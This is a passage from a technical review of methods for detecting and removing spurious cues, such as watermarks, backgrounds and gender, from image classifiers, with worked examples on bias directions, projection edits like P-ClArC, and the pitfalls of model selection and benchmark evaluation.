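$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f_E(x_i') - f_E(x_i) \right|,$$

or, more simply, the share of pairs for which the network's answer changes. The marked copy can also hide part of the object. Bareeva and colleagues inserted a green box into pictures of synthetic birds and noted that it sometimes covered the beak. Inserting a neutral patch of the same size would show how much of the response comes from the lost information.

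Without such pairs, researchers can estimate the response from a bias direction $v$. Delzer and Bender give the formula for this *conceptual sensitivity*,

$$S = \nabla_h\, g(h) \cdot v,$$

which is the rate at which the output changes as the representation moves along $v$. It is a poor test of an edit that removes the same $v$. If the edit deletes all variation along $v$, then moving along $v$ before the edit has no effect on the output, and $S$ for the edited network is exactly zero. This would be true of any vector, including one that has nothing to do with the cue.

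A real reflection moves the representation only partly along the estimated direction. When Bareeva and colleagues estimated the direction from existing lesion photographs, its cosine similarity with the actual change in the representation was at most 0.47. With a similarity of 0.47, projecting out the direction leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.47^2}$, or about 88%, of the length of the change. The network could therefore have zero sensitivity to $v$ and still respond strongly to reflections.

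The *random-direction control* tests whether removing an arbitrary direction works as well as removing the estimated one. Researchers apply the same edit with many random vectors and compare the results with those from the estimated direction. They also have to repeat the rest of their procedure with each random vector, because it could raise the score even if the estimated direction were useless. Delzer and Bender, for example, followed their projection with up to 100 passes of further training and searched over layers and ways of estimating the direction.

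Projecting out a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions removes on average $1/d$ of a vector's squared length. In the 512-dimensional last representation of a ResNet-18, that is about 0.2%, so the edit barely changes anything. This control is useful for checking the rest of the procedure, but it is a weak test of the bias direction. For a stricter control, researchers can pick random directions along which the representations vary as much as they do along the bias direction.

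An edit can score perfectly on some of these measurements and still fail others. Replacing every representation with one fixed vector makes the cue unreadable and stops the output from responding to it, but the network then gives the same answer to every image. Setting the final layer's weight on the cue to zero also stops the output from responding to it, but leaves the cue in the representation.

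### What "clean" means

For a watermark, "clean" is easy to define because the unmarked photograph $x$ exists. The clean output is the network's output on that photograph, $f(x)$. An ideal edit would leave $f(x)$ unchanged and make $f(x')$, the output on the marked copy, equal to it.

Unlike a cue that can be absent, gender and background have some value in every image. Pasting a bird onto plain grey doesn't remove the background, because grey is also a background, and one the network has rarely seen. For the two stain colours in Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender treated the choice of "clean" value as a hyperparameter.

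The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a network computes

$$z = 2b + s,$$

where the background $b$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, the bird $s$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and a positive $z$ means "waterbird". An edit that treats land as clean sets $b$ to $-1$ for every image. Another edit sets $b$ to the midpoint, 0.

| Group | Original score | Every background set to land | Every background set to the midpoint |
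|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −3 (right) | −3 (right) | −1 (right) |
| Landbird on water | 1 (wrong) | −3 (right) | −1 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Waterbird on water | 3 (right) | −1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |

Both edits make the network's output independent of the background. But after the first, the network labels every bird a landbird, including the waterbirds on water that it used to label correctly. Researchers who tested only the "clean" land images would see no change.

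For cues like these, success can only mean accuracy that is both high and equal across all groups, since a network that guesses at random also achieves equality. Small differences may remain even if the network ignores the cue. Blond men in CelebA, for instance, may have hair that is harder to classify, or their images may be mislabeled more often.

### A watermark example

Even with a clear definition of "clean", two reasonable summaries of the same results can favour different edits. Suppose a model scores 92% on clean images and 60% on the same images with a watermark. Edit A changes these scores to 91% and 85%, and edit B changes both to 80%. Edit B is better if the summary is the gap between the two scores, but edit A is better if it is accuracy on the watermarked images.

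| | Clean | Watermarked | Gap | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 60% | 32 points | 60% |
| Edit A | 91% | 85% | 6 points | 85% |
| Edit B | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |

B has the smaller gap, but A does better on the worse score. A is plainly the better edit here because it is more accurate on both kinds of image. B closes the gap partly by lowering the original model's accuracy on clean images by 12 percentage points. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the scores themselves. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), for example, reports the gap between average and worst-group accuracy and looks for both a small gap and high worst-group accuracy.

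Whether A is better than leaving the model alone depends on how common the watermark is. If a share $p$ of images carries it, the original model's overall accuracy is $92 - 32p$ and edit A's is $91 - 6p$. Edit A is ahead when

$$91 - 6p > 92 - 32p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{1}{26} \approx 3.8\%.$$

An edit that loses $c$ points on clean images and gains $m$ points on marked ones breaks even when the share of marked images is $p = c/(c+m)$. For edit B, this is $12/(12+20)$, or 37.5%.

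This calculation assumes that watermarks mislead the model as often in deployment as they do in the test. If watermarks usually agree with the label in deployment, the original model may score above 92% on marked images, in which case the edit would not improve overall accuracy however many images were marked. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, although a hospital whose scans all carry the mark would benefit from edit A even if its scans were only 1% of the total.

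### Lower harm without better predictions

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in image classifiers that experts can correct. These models first predict descriptive concepts, such as the margin of a lesion on a breast ultrasound, and then use them to predict a diagnosis. A radiologist can correct a concept, which changes the diagnosis and sometimes makes it worse. Some training methods try to reduce this harm.

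Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in the model's loss after a correction. Lai and colleagues separate the harm $H$ from the useful gain $G$:

$$H = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, \Delta\ell)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, -\Delta\ell)],$$

so the average loss after correction is the loss before it, plus $H$, minus $G$. Harm can fall because corrections have become better. It can also fall because the model barely responds to any correction, or because its uncorrected predictions were so poor that there was less to lose.

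On ultrasound images, training for the worst possible correction rather than the average one reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. The models being compared had the same starting predictions. On one public dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073, so the loss after correction was 0.034 higher. The 21 comparisons share data and models, so they are not independent. A separate set of 146 cases showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be chance.

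On photographs of 200 bird species, a penalty on harm reduced harm in all 80 sets of concepts tested. It also raised the loss in all 80, and almost all of that increase was present before any correction. Lai and colleagues could match the penalised model's harm, with a lower loss, by taking a model without the penalty and shrinking its responses to corrections, typically to about 13% of their size. This comparison serves much the same purpose as testing an edit against a random direction, which is to check whether something trivial works as well.

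These experiments concern expert corrections, not bias removal, but edits can be assessed the same way. Edit A's one-point loss of accuracy on clean images could mean that it made 1 right answer in 100 wrong and corrected none, or that it made 6 wrong and corrected 5. In the second case, the edit changes the network's behaviour far more than the drop in accuracy suggests. Counting both kinds of change needs only the network's answers before and after the edit.

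### How model selection can undo a benchmark

Every edit has settings, such as the layer, direction and strength. Researchers try several and keep whichever does best on the validation set. If that set has the same correlation as the training data, choosing by overall accuracy favors settings that leave the cue in place. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) points out that any setting that makes a correction behave like ordinary training will probably have the highest validation accuracy and so be selected. The paper proposes a score, the "Price of Unawareness", that measures how much worst-group accuracy a method loses when researchers choose its settings without group labels.

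Most comparisons avoid this problem by using group labels to select models. Park and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, so even the methods that need no group labels for training used them for selection. This treats the methods equally, but someone without group labels should expect lower scores.

Validation labels can also be a large source of extra information. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 minority-group images, compared with 240 in the training set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes labelled validation images from the same distribution as the test images, and gives more weight to training images that resemble a chosen mix of the validation groups. Such a method learns from the validation set's group labels, even though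 it needs none on the training images.

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. For the method in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), the best and worst settings differed in worst-group accuracy by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars. The seven correction methods in Park and colleagues' comparison differed by at most 2.4 points on CelebA.

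Selection is especially unreliable when the validation groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender's main datasets have two validation images in each minority group, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average group accuracy by 12.5. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a minority group after one edit and on 50% after another. If the errors are independent, the better edit scores higher on two validation images 47% of the time, ties 36% of the time and scores lower 17% of the time.

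Delzer and Bender tried to correct the network on the symmetric face dataset with Group DRO. With the true group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. It rose to 40.8% with much worse labels, which came from an automatic tool that clusters images by which parts the network relied on. The tool put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with opaque watermarks, and only 6 of them belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the two-image validation groups.

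*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for many groups at once, recommends tuning on overall loss when validation data are scarce, because worst-group loss is too noisy. Its experiments don't cover images with spurious cues, so the advice may not carry over. On a validation set with the training correlation, overall loss is stable but mostly reflects performance on the groups where the cue predicts the label. For datasets with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests tuning on the average of the three worst groups, which produced higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than tuning on the single worst group. With only four groups, though, that average could hide poor performance on the worst one.

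### Selection rules, metrics and benchmarks that disagree

The largest study of these choices is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In one experiment, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels. This table gives the worst-group accuracy lost, in points, compared with stopping at the best possible moment:

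| Stop when the validation set shows the highest | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

This result is encouraging because worst-class accuracy needs only the class labels. However, the result depends on the bias making one class noticeably less accurate than the other. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric face dataset, a network that uses only the watermark gets 98% of each class right on validation images with the same correlation. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor this network over one that ignores the watermark and scores 90% on every group.

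Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 healthy people, so its accuracy on the sick and its precision are both 60%. Another finds 45 and wrongly flags 95. Its accuracy is 90% on both the sick and the healthy, but its precision is only 32%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

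Variation between training runs adds uncertainty. Without group labels, ordinary training scored 69.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, and Group DRO scored 73.1%. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) re-examined these results in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* and found that the benchmarks rank methods differently. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting, is second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. This reversal depends on the setup, since the same method comes first on both datasets in Yang and colleagues' runs without any group labels.

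Part of the explanation is that some benchmarks are hard for reasons other than the spurious cue. To measure this, Bell and colleagues compare a network from ordinary training with one whose training gave small groups more weight. Their statistic is

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary network})}.$$

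A large $K$ means discouraging reliance on the cue helps a lot. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. A method that does badly on NICO++ may therefore still be good at removing a spurious cue. Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ for one's own data and trusting the benchmark with the most similar value, but this again requires group labels.

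## Finding the direction that encodes the bias

Most edits to a representation need a *bias direction*, a vector $v$ in representation space along which the spurious cue varies. If adding a watermark shifts an image's representation mostly in one direction, $v$ should point in that direction. Researchers have to estimate $v$ from examples, and if the estimate points partly along a core feature, the edit will remove some of that feature too.

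### Concept activation vectors

The standard estimate is the *concept activation vector*. As Delzer and Bender recount, Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to measure how strongly a network responds to a concept that people can name. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer, and write $h$ for its representation of an image and $g$ for the layers after it.
2. Collect images with the cue and images without it, and compute $h$ for each.
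3. Train a linear classifier, with weights $w$ and a constant $c$, to tell the two sets of representations apart.
4. Use $w$, scaled to length one, as $v$. The boundary $w^\top h + c = 0$ is a flat surface, and $w$ is its normal vector, which means it is perpendicular to the surface.

A convolutional layer computes a grid of numbers for each channel, one per image region. Researchers can keep the whole grid or reduce each channel to its mean or maximum, which gives a shorter and probably less noisy vector. Averaging could obscure a small cue, though, because a watermark that affects one position in a 7-by-7 grid changes only one of the 49 numbers being averaged.

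Researchers can use $v$ to compute the conceptual sensitivity $S = \nabla_h g(h) \cdot v$ introduced earlier. The gradient differs from image to image, so Kim and colleagues summarised it as the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. A share near 50% means the direction has no consistent effect. The share ignores the size of $S$, so a network that responds to the cue very weakly but always with the same sign scores 0% or 100%.

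### The pattern version

Training chooses weights that separate the two sets of images well, and these don't always point along the cue. Suppose the cue $b = \pm 1$ affects only the second of two coordinates, and both coordinates share the same noise $n$:

$$h = (n,\; b + n).$$

Subtracting the first coordinate from the second recovers $b$ exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(-1, 1)$. This vector is 45 degrees away from the true cue axis, $(0, 1)$. The first coordinate contains no information about the cue, and the classifier uses it only to cancel the noise.

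Pahde and colleagues proposed an alternative, the *pattern* concept activation vector. With $q = 1$ for images that have the cue and $q = 0$ for the rest, it is

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}.$$

Each entry of the pattern is the slope from a regression of one coordinate of $h$ on the cue label. If a share $p$ of the images has the cue, and the two sets have mean representations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the covariance of $h$ with the label is $p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and the variance of the label is $p(1-p)$. The pattern is their ratio, the difference of means $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. In the example it is $(0, 2)$, exactly along the cue axis, because noise unrelated to the cue averages out. Delzer and Bender report that in Pahde and colleagues' experiments, pattern vectors aligned with the cue's direction better than classifier weights did when the representations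 were noisy.

### When the cue goes along with the class

Averaging does not help with a property that is correlated with the cue, and in these benchmarks the class itself is such a property. Take a representation with two coordinates, $h = (s, b)$, where $s = \pm 1$ encodes the class and $b = \pm 1$ the cue. The classes are equally common, and $s$ and $b$ agree in 95% of images. Among images with the cue, $s$ averages $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Among images without it, $s$ averages $-0.9$. The difference of means is

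$$(0.9,\; 1) - (-0.9,\; -1) = (1.8,\; 2),$$

which is 42 degrees off the cue axis, since $\arctan(1.8/2) = 42°$. Within the class $s = 1$, the two means are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and their difference is $(0, 2)$. Delzer and Bender therefore compute both kinds of vector from images of a single class.

A linear classifier is also affected, and how much depends on the noise. If each coordinate has added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a linear discriminant (a standard linear classifier) has weights proportional to $\left(1.8/(0.19 + \sigma^2),\; 2/\sigma^2\right)$. When the cue coordinate is noisy, the class provides extra evidence about the cue, so the classifier gives weight to the class as well.

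| Estimate | Angle from the true cue axis |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, all images | 42° |
| Linear discriminant, all images, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 37° |
| Linear discriminant, all images, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ | 17° |
| Difference of means, one class | 0° |

A contaminated direction can make an unbiased network look biased. Suppose the network's output is $s$, so it does not depend on the cue. Its sensitivity is 0 along the true axis but 0.67 along $(1.8, 2)$ scaled to length one.

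The drawback of using one class is that few of its images break the correlation. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric training sets, each class has 8 images with one value of the cue and 392 with the other. Suppose the representation has 512 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The random error in the within-class difference then has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{512 \times 0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{392}\right)} \approx 4.0,$$

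twice the length of the true difference, and the estimate ends up about 64 degrees off. An estimate from all 800 images is only about 46 degrees off.

The within-class estimate is probably still better for editing. Its error is spread over hundreds of directions, so the part along the class axis is only about 4% of the vector's length, compared with 67% for the estimate from all images.

Estimating the bias direction from a single class removes only the influence of the class. Blond men in CelebA differ from blond women in hair length as well as gender, so a vector computed from blond people alone will include both.

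### Encoded or used

An accurate direction shows only that the representation contains the cue, which the network may not use. Rane and colleagues built a method called ICON to distinguish cues the network uses from those its representation only contains. It measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label.

ICON needs a few hundred images with labels for the class and for every concept suspected of causing bias. It first finds a weighted sum of the layer's activations and a weighted sum of the labels whose covariance is largest. It subtracts what these sums explain and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1%. For each pair, it then regresses the activation sum on the labels one at a time, starting with the label that has the largest weight. A label's share is the fraction of the variance that it explains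 and the earlier labels did not. The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to one.

In the two-coordinate model, a network that represents only the class has $h = s$. The cue correlates with $s$ at 0.9, so on its own it appears to explain $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in $h$. If the class label enters the regression first, the cue explains no additional variance.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on their ten skin-lesion networks, trained with the lens on 0% to 90% of melanomas. Across these networks, the lens's share of importance at the output, relative to the other artifacts and the diagnoses, rose from about 0% to 43%. They also measured reliance separately by comparing accuracy on images with the lens inserted in the usual proportion to accuracy on images without it. Accuracy with the lens inserted was 0.2 points higher for the network trained at 10% and 7.0 points higher for the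 network trained at 90%.

They then audited the network trained on images without the lens, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance every time. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained to detect the lens, converted to the same scale, implied an importance of up to 12%. Scores from concept activation vectors stayed high and varied without a clear trend.

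The results were similar for the timestamp, which no network had seen in training. ICON again stayed below 1%, the difference-of-means vector gave about 9%, and the classifier-based vector varied between 0.5% and 11% on test sets that differed only slightly. An equal split among the 18 variables would give each 5.6%.

The two-coordinate model predicts these false alarms, but they come from a somewhat unfair test of the difference of means. Rane and colleagues computed the difference over all images with and without the concept, not within one class, so they did not test the recommended version.

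ICON can also make the opposite error. It assigns shared variance to the variable with the largest weight, so if the cue and the class almost always agree in the test images, it could attribute most of a real shortcut's effect to the class label. Rane and colleagues compared the ten networks on images in which the correlation was only 0.30. Someone whose only labelled images have the training correlation may get a less reliable answer.

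A test on brain scans gives some independent support. ICON attributed a network's predictions of binge drinking mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Layers and spread-out cues

In the lens experiment, the early layers encoded the lens in both the clean network and one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, since the lens was in the pictures. The networks differed only nearer the output, where the lens faded from the clean network's representation but remained prominent in the other's. An accurate lens direction in an early layer would therefore not have been evidence of bias.

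Later layers usually separate complex concepts better, but a simple cue can be clearer in an earlier layer. Delzer and Bender compared two layers of a network that relied on background brightness to classify synthetic squares. When they grouped images by what the network had relied on, the groups matched brightness better at layer 6 than at layer 12, the last layer before the classifier. For faces, follicles and tissue slides, one of the last two layers usually worked best. They found these layers by trial and error, which was possible because they already knew the cue.

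Gender is a harder case in any layer because it is spread over many features. Suppose it shifts five coordinates equally and the network uses only one of them, such as the one for make-up. The gender direction then has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with the coordinate the network uses.

### Finding a cue that nobody has labelled

So far, someone has had to label which images contain the cue. *Spectral relevance analysis* is the clustering tool that Delzer and Bender used to produce such labels automatically for Group DRO. It starts with a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to each answer. One way to make the heatmap is to start with the output score and pass it back through the network. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the input of neuron $j$ in the next layer, it receives

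$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the heatmap's pixel values add up to the output score. The analysis then links each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, uses these links to give each image a few coordinates, and looks for clusters. If some pictures of horses have heatmaps centred on the animal and others on a copyright notice, the two groups should form separate clusters. A person inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a spurious cue.

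Delzer and Bender's 2026 tests were discouraging. The analysis labelled nearly all images correctly when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a square, but it produced no usable labels for gender. For watermark opacity, it produced labels in only one of two versions of the dataset, and those included the mostly wrong labels for unsmiling faces mentioned earlier.

In one version of the tissue slides, the clusters matched the slide colour for 71% of the healthy images assigned to one colour and 65% of those assigned to the other, where guessing would give 50%. In the other version, some images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and the analysis grouped healthy tissue by the bar instead of the colour.

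Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable clusters, so Delzer and Bender drew most of them by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have obtained the same results. The task was also unusually hard because their minority groups were tiny. A watermark that is either present or absent, as in the original demonstration of the method, should be easier to find than one that varies in opacity.

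In some of the apparent failures, the analysis may have found a real bias other than the intended one. For hair colour in CelebA, it often grouped faces by background colour, and Delzer and Bender suspect that background and hair colour were correlated in their sample. Using a different method, Vitry and colleagues also found a background-colour component in a different network trained on the same task.

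### Ranking components by the network's errors

Vitry and colleagues' method (May 2026) uses the network's mistakes to find the cue. It needs a trained network and a set of images with class labels, but no cue labels. For each class, they collect the images that the network assigns to that class, cut them into patches and compute the activations for each patch in the last hidden layer. These activations are never negative, so the method can approximate them as sums of a few non-negative components:

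$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0, \; W \ge 0.$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one patch, each column of $W$ is a component, and $U$ records how much of each component a patch contains. Components can only add to one another, so they tend to correspond to recognisable things such as feathers or waves. Vitry and colleagues used ten components per class on both CelebA and Waterbirds.

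The next step is to find the components that would have to change for the network to correct its errors. For a misclassified image with representation $h$ and correct label $y$, they move the representation, not the network's weights, one large step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$h' = h - d\, \nabla_h L(g(h), y).$$

They set any negative entries to zero and recompute the components. A waterbird the network missed has the shape of a waterbird but may lack a water background, so the step should add water. A landbird it mistook for a waterbird probably has water behind it, so the step should remove water. A component's score is the average of the net share of missed images in which the step adds it and the net share of false alarms in which the step removes it.

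Suppose a network misses 40 waterbirds and mislabels 20 landbirds as waterbirds. A "sea" component is present in 5 of the missed waterbirds before the step and 33 after it, a net gain of 28/40 = 0.7. It is present in 18 of the mislabeled landbirds before and 4 after, a net loss of 14/20 = 0.7, so its score is 0.7. A "feathers" component that goes from 30 to 34 in the missed waterbirds and from 4 to 2 in the mislabeled landbirds scores 0.1.

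On Waterbirds, components that scored above 0.55 responded mainly to background. Vitry and colleagues used this value as their threshold and suppressed every component above it. For each suppressed component $w_k$, they subtracted $u_k w_k$ from the image's representation, where $u_k$ is the amount of $w_k$ in the image. They then rescaled the result to the representation's original length. As a control, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen components.

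| Accuracy over ten runs (%) | Overall | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unedited | 82.1 | 69.1 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds, identified components suppressed | 86.4 | 77.6 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds, random components suppressed | 84.8 | 66.8 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA, unedited | 95.3 | 81.3 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| CelebA, identified components suppressed | 94.9 | 86.4 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
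| CelebA, random components suppressed | 94.1 | 79.3 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. Suppressing random components did not reproduce the gain in worst-group accuracy, and this control was stricter than it looks, because about 4 components chosen at random from at most 20 will on average include about one of the identified ones. The class sizes imply that accuracy on landbirds also rose, from about 86% to 89%, so the edit did not just make the network predict "waterbird" more often. Worst-group accuracy is still well below the 86.7% to 92.9% that Vitry and colleagues cite for methods that retrain with cue labels, although those methods used a larger network.

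The CelebA result is weaker. Its ± figures are labeled as standard errors, but a standard error of 17.9 over ten runs would require a standard deviation of about 57 points, which is impossible for accuracies between 0% and 100%. If the figures are standard deviations instead, the identified components beat random ones by 8.4 points with a standard error of about 6, so the difference could be due to chance.

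The gain may also have little to do with gender. The test set has about 6.5 times as many non-blond people as blond ones, so the table implies that accuracy on non-blond people fell from about 97.5% to 96.2% as accuracy on blond people rose from 81.3% to 86.4%. Lowering the network's threshold for classifying someone as blond would produce the same pattern. A useful test would compare the edited network with an unedited one whose threshold is set to give the same accuracy on non-blond people.

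The components make this explanation plausible. One flagged in the "not blond" class responds only to dark hair, which is close to the core feature for that class. Others respond to lips, eye make-up or foreheads. Vitry and colleagues measured how well the presence of each component matched the annotated cue, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For background in Waterbirds, flagged components averaged 0.39 and the others 0.15. For gender in CelebA, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12, and no component exceeded 0.4. The researchers conclude that small patches cannot capture gender as a single component, and that the flagged components contain only part of it.

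The paper describes its results on Colored MNIST as mixed. In this version of the dataset, each of the ten digits has its own usual colour. Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% without an edit. Suppressing the identified components lowered it to 23.0%, 15.0% or 30.4%, depending on how colour and digit were related in the images used to find them. Random suppression lowered it further, to 11.1%, 4.6% and 19.1% respectively, so the method had found something related to colour. But removing it never helped the worst group, probably because the same components also carried information about the digit's shape.

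The method can also flag components when there is no bias. In networks trained on digits with random colours, it flagged one or two components on average. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. None of these components scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have prevented this drop, but it could miss real cues elsewhere.

### When there are no revealing errors

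The gradient method needs images that the network misclassifies because of the cue. If every waterbird in the available data is on water, the network's errors won't show that it relies on the background. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024), a method for models such as CLIP, avoids this problem by examining the classifier's weights.

They start with a linear classifier whose weights for each class are the model's vector for the class name. As they train it on labelled images, the weights move away from the name and towards whatever predicts the label. They then take phrases from automatic captions of the training images, discard those that describe a class, and compute the vector $m_i$ for each remaining phrase. With $w_k$ as the trained weights for class $k$, a phrase scores

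$$w_k^\top m_i - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top m_i,$$

which is high if the phrase fits this class much better than some other class. For "fire truck" in ImageNet, the method picked out firefighters. A photograph that showed firefighters and a peafowl, but no truck, did get the label "fire truck", even though the peafowl has an ImageNet class of its own.

To test the phrases, Păduraru and colleagues added them to CLIP's text descriptions of the classes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.2% to 50.3%, compared with 48.1% for phrases from an earlier method based on errors. On CelebA it rose only from 72.8% to 73.1%, while average accuracy fell by 2 points. The method should help most where revealing errors are rare, but both datasets contain plenty of them, so this comparison does not test that case. The method can also find only what a caption mentions, so it may miss a faint watermark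 or the tint of a microscope slide.

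## Projecting the direction out, and what happens to clean images

Once researchers have a bias direction, they can stop a network from using it by giving every image the same value along that direction. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) call this edit *projective class artifact compensation*, or P-ClArC, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. It runs as an extra layer inside the trained network and needs no further training, but it applies to every image, including clean ones.

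### How the projection works

Write $a$ for an image's representation, $v$ for the bias direction scaled to length one, and $z$ for the mean representation of clean images. The edit replaces $a$ with

$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z.$$

The number $v^\top a$ measures how far $a$ extends along $v$, and $vv^\top a$ is the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. The first term subtracts that part and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. The second term adds back the average amount along $v$ in clean images. Of all vectors with that amount along $v$, $a'$ is the closest to $a$.

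Leaving the amount along $v$ at zero would usually be a mistake. Suppose clean images average 5 along $v$ and watermarked ones average 9. The later layers may never have received a value of 0 in training, so their response to it is hard to predict. Setting every image to 5 instead makes watermarked images resemble clean ones, and it hardly changes the clean ones if they were all close to 5 already. This holds only if $v$ encodes nothing except the cue, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

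In a network's last representation, the edit is equivalent to changing the final classifier. A score of $w^\top a + c$ becomes

$$w^\top (I - vv^\top)\,a + \left(c + (w^\top v)(v^\top z)\right).$$

The classifier loses its weight along $v$, and $z$ affects only the constant. Choosing $z$ therefore amounts to choosing a threshold.

In the two-coordinate model, $s$ encodes the class, $b$ encodes the cue, and the two agree in 95% of images. The effect of the projection depends heavily on the choice of $v$, the direction removed. Clean images have $b = -1$ and mostly belong to the class $s = -1$, so their mean is $z = (-0.9, -1)$. The mixed direction is the difference between the mean of all images with the cue and the mean of all images without it, which is $(1.8, 2)$ scaled to length one.

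| Original $(s, b)$ | $v$ on the cue axis, clean $z$ | Mixed $v$, $z = 0$ | Mixed $v$, clean $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.06, −0.05) | (−0.84, −1.05) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.05, −0.94) | (0.15, −1.94) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.05, 0.94) | (−1.95, −0.06) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.06, 0.05) | (−0.96, −0.95) |

If $v$ lies on the cue axis, the edit doesn't change the class coordinate. With the mixed direction and $z = 0$, a typical majority image keeps only about 6% of its class evidence. This edit harms even a network that uses only $s$ and so has no bias to remove. If each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that network classifies 97.7% of images in every group correctly before the edit, but only about 56% of those in the majority groups afterwards.

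Using the clean mean with the mixed direction causes a different problem. Because most clean images belong to class $s = -1$, $z$ contains evidence for that class, and the edit adds it to every image. Images at (1, 1) end up on the wrong side. Clean images at (1, −1) stay on the right side but keep only 15% of their class evidence. Taking $z$ from clean images of class $s = 1$ would leave those images unchanged, but clean images of the other class would keep only about 10% of their class evidence.

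### Adding the artifact instead

The augmentative variant, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes $z$ from images that contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender describe this as giving every image the artifact. The network associates the artifact with one class, so at first it tends to assign every image to that class. Researchers therefore have to fine-tune the layers after the edit. The artifact no longer distinguishes one image from another, so these layers have to learn to use other features. The earlier layers stay fixed, because further training could move the cue to a direction that $v$ doesn't cover.

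In their own experiments, Anders and colleagues added the artifact to a random share of images from all classes. This also breaks the correlation, because the artifact becomes about equally common in every class. They could add the artifact to the photographs, by pasting in a watermark, or to the representation. Adding a watermark is easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath.

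P-ClArC takes less compute, but the network cannot learn a replacement for the lost cue. Making marked images resemble clean ones may be enough without a replacement if the artifact occurs in only one class and the network already classifies clean images well. For gender or stain colour, the two variants are hard to distinguish because neither value is naturally the clean one.

### The original experiments

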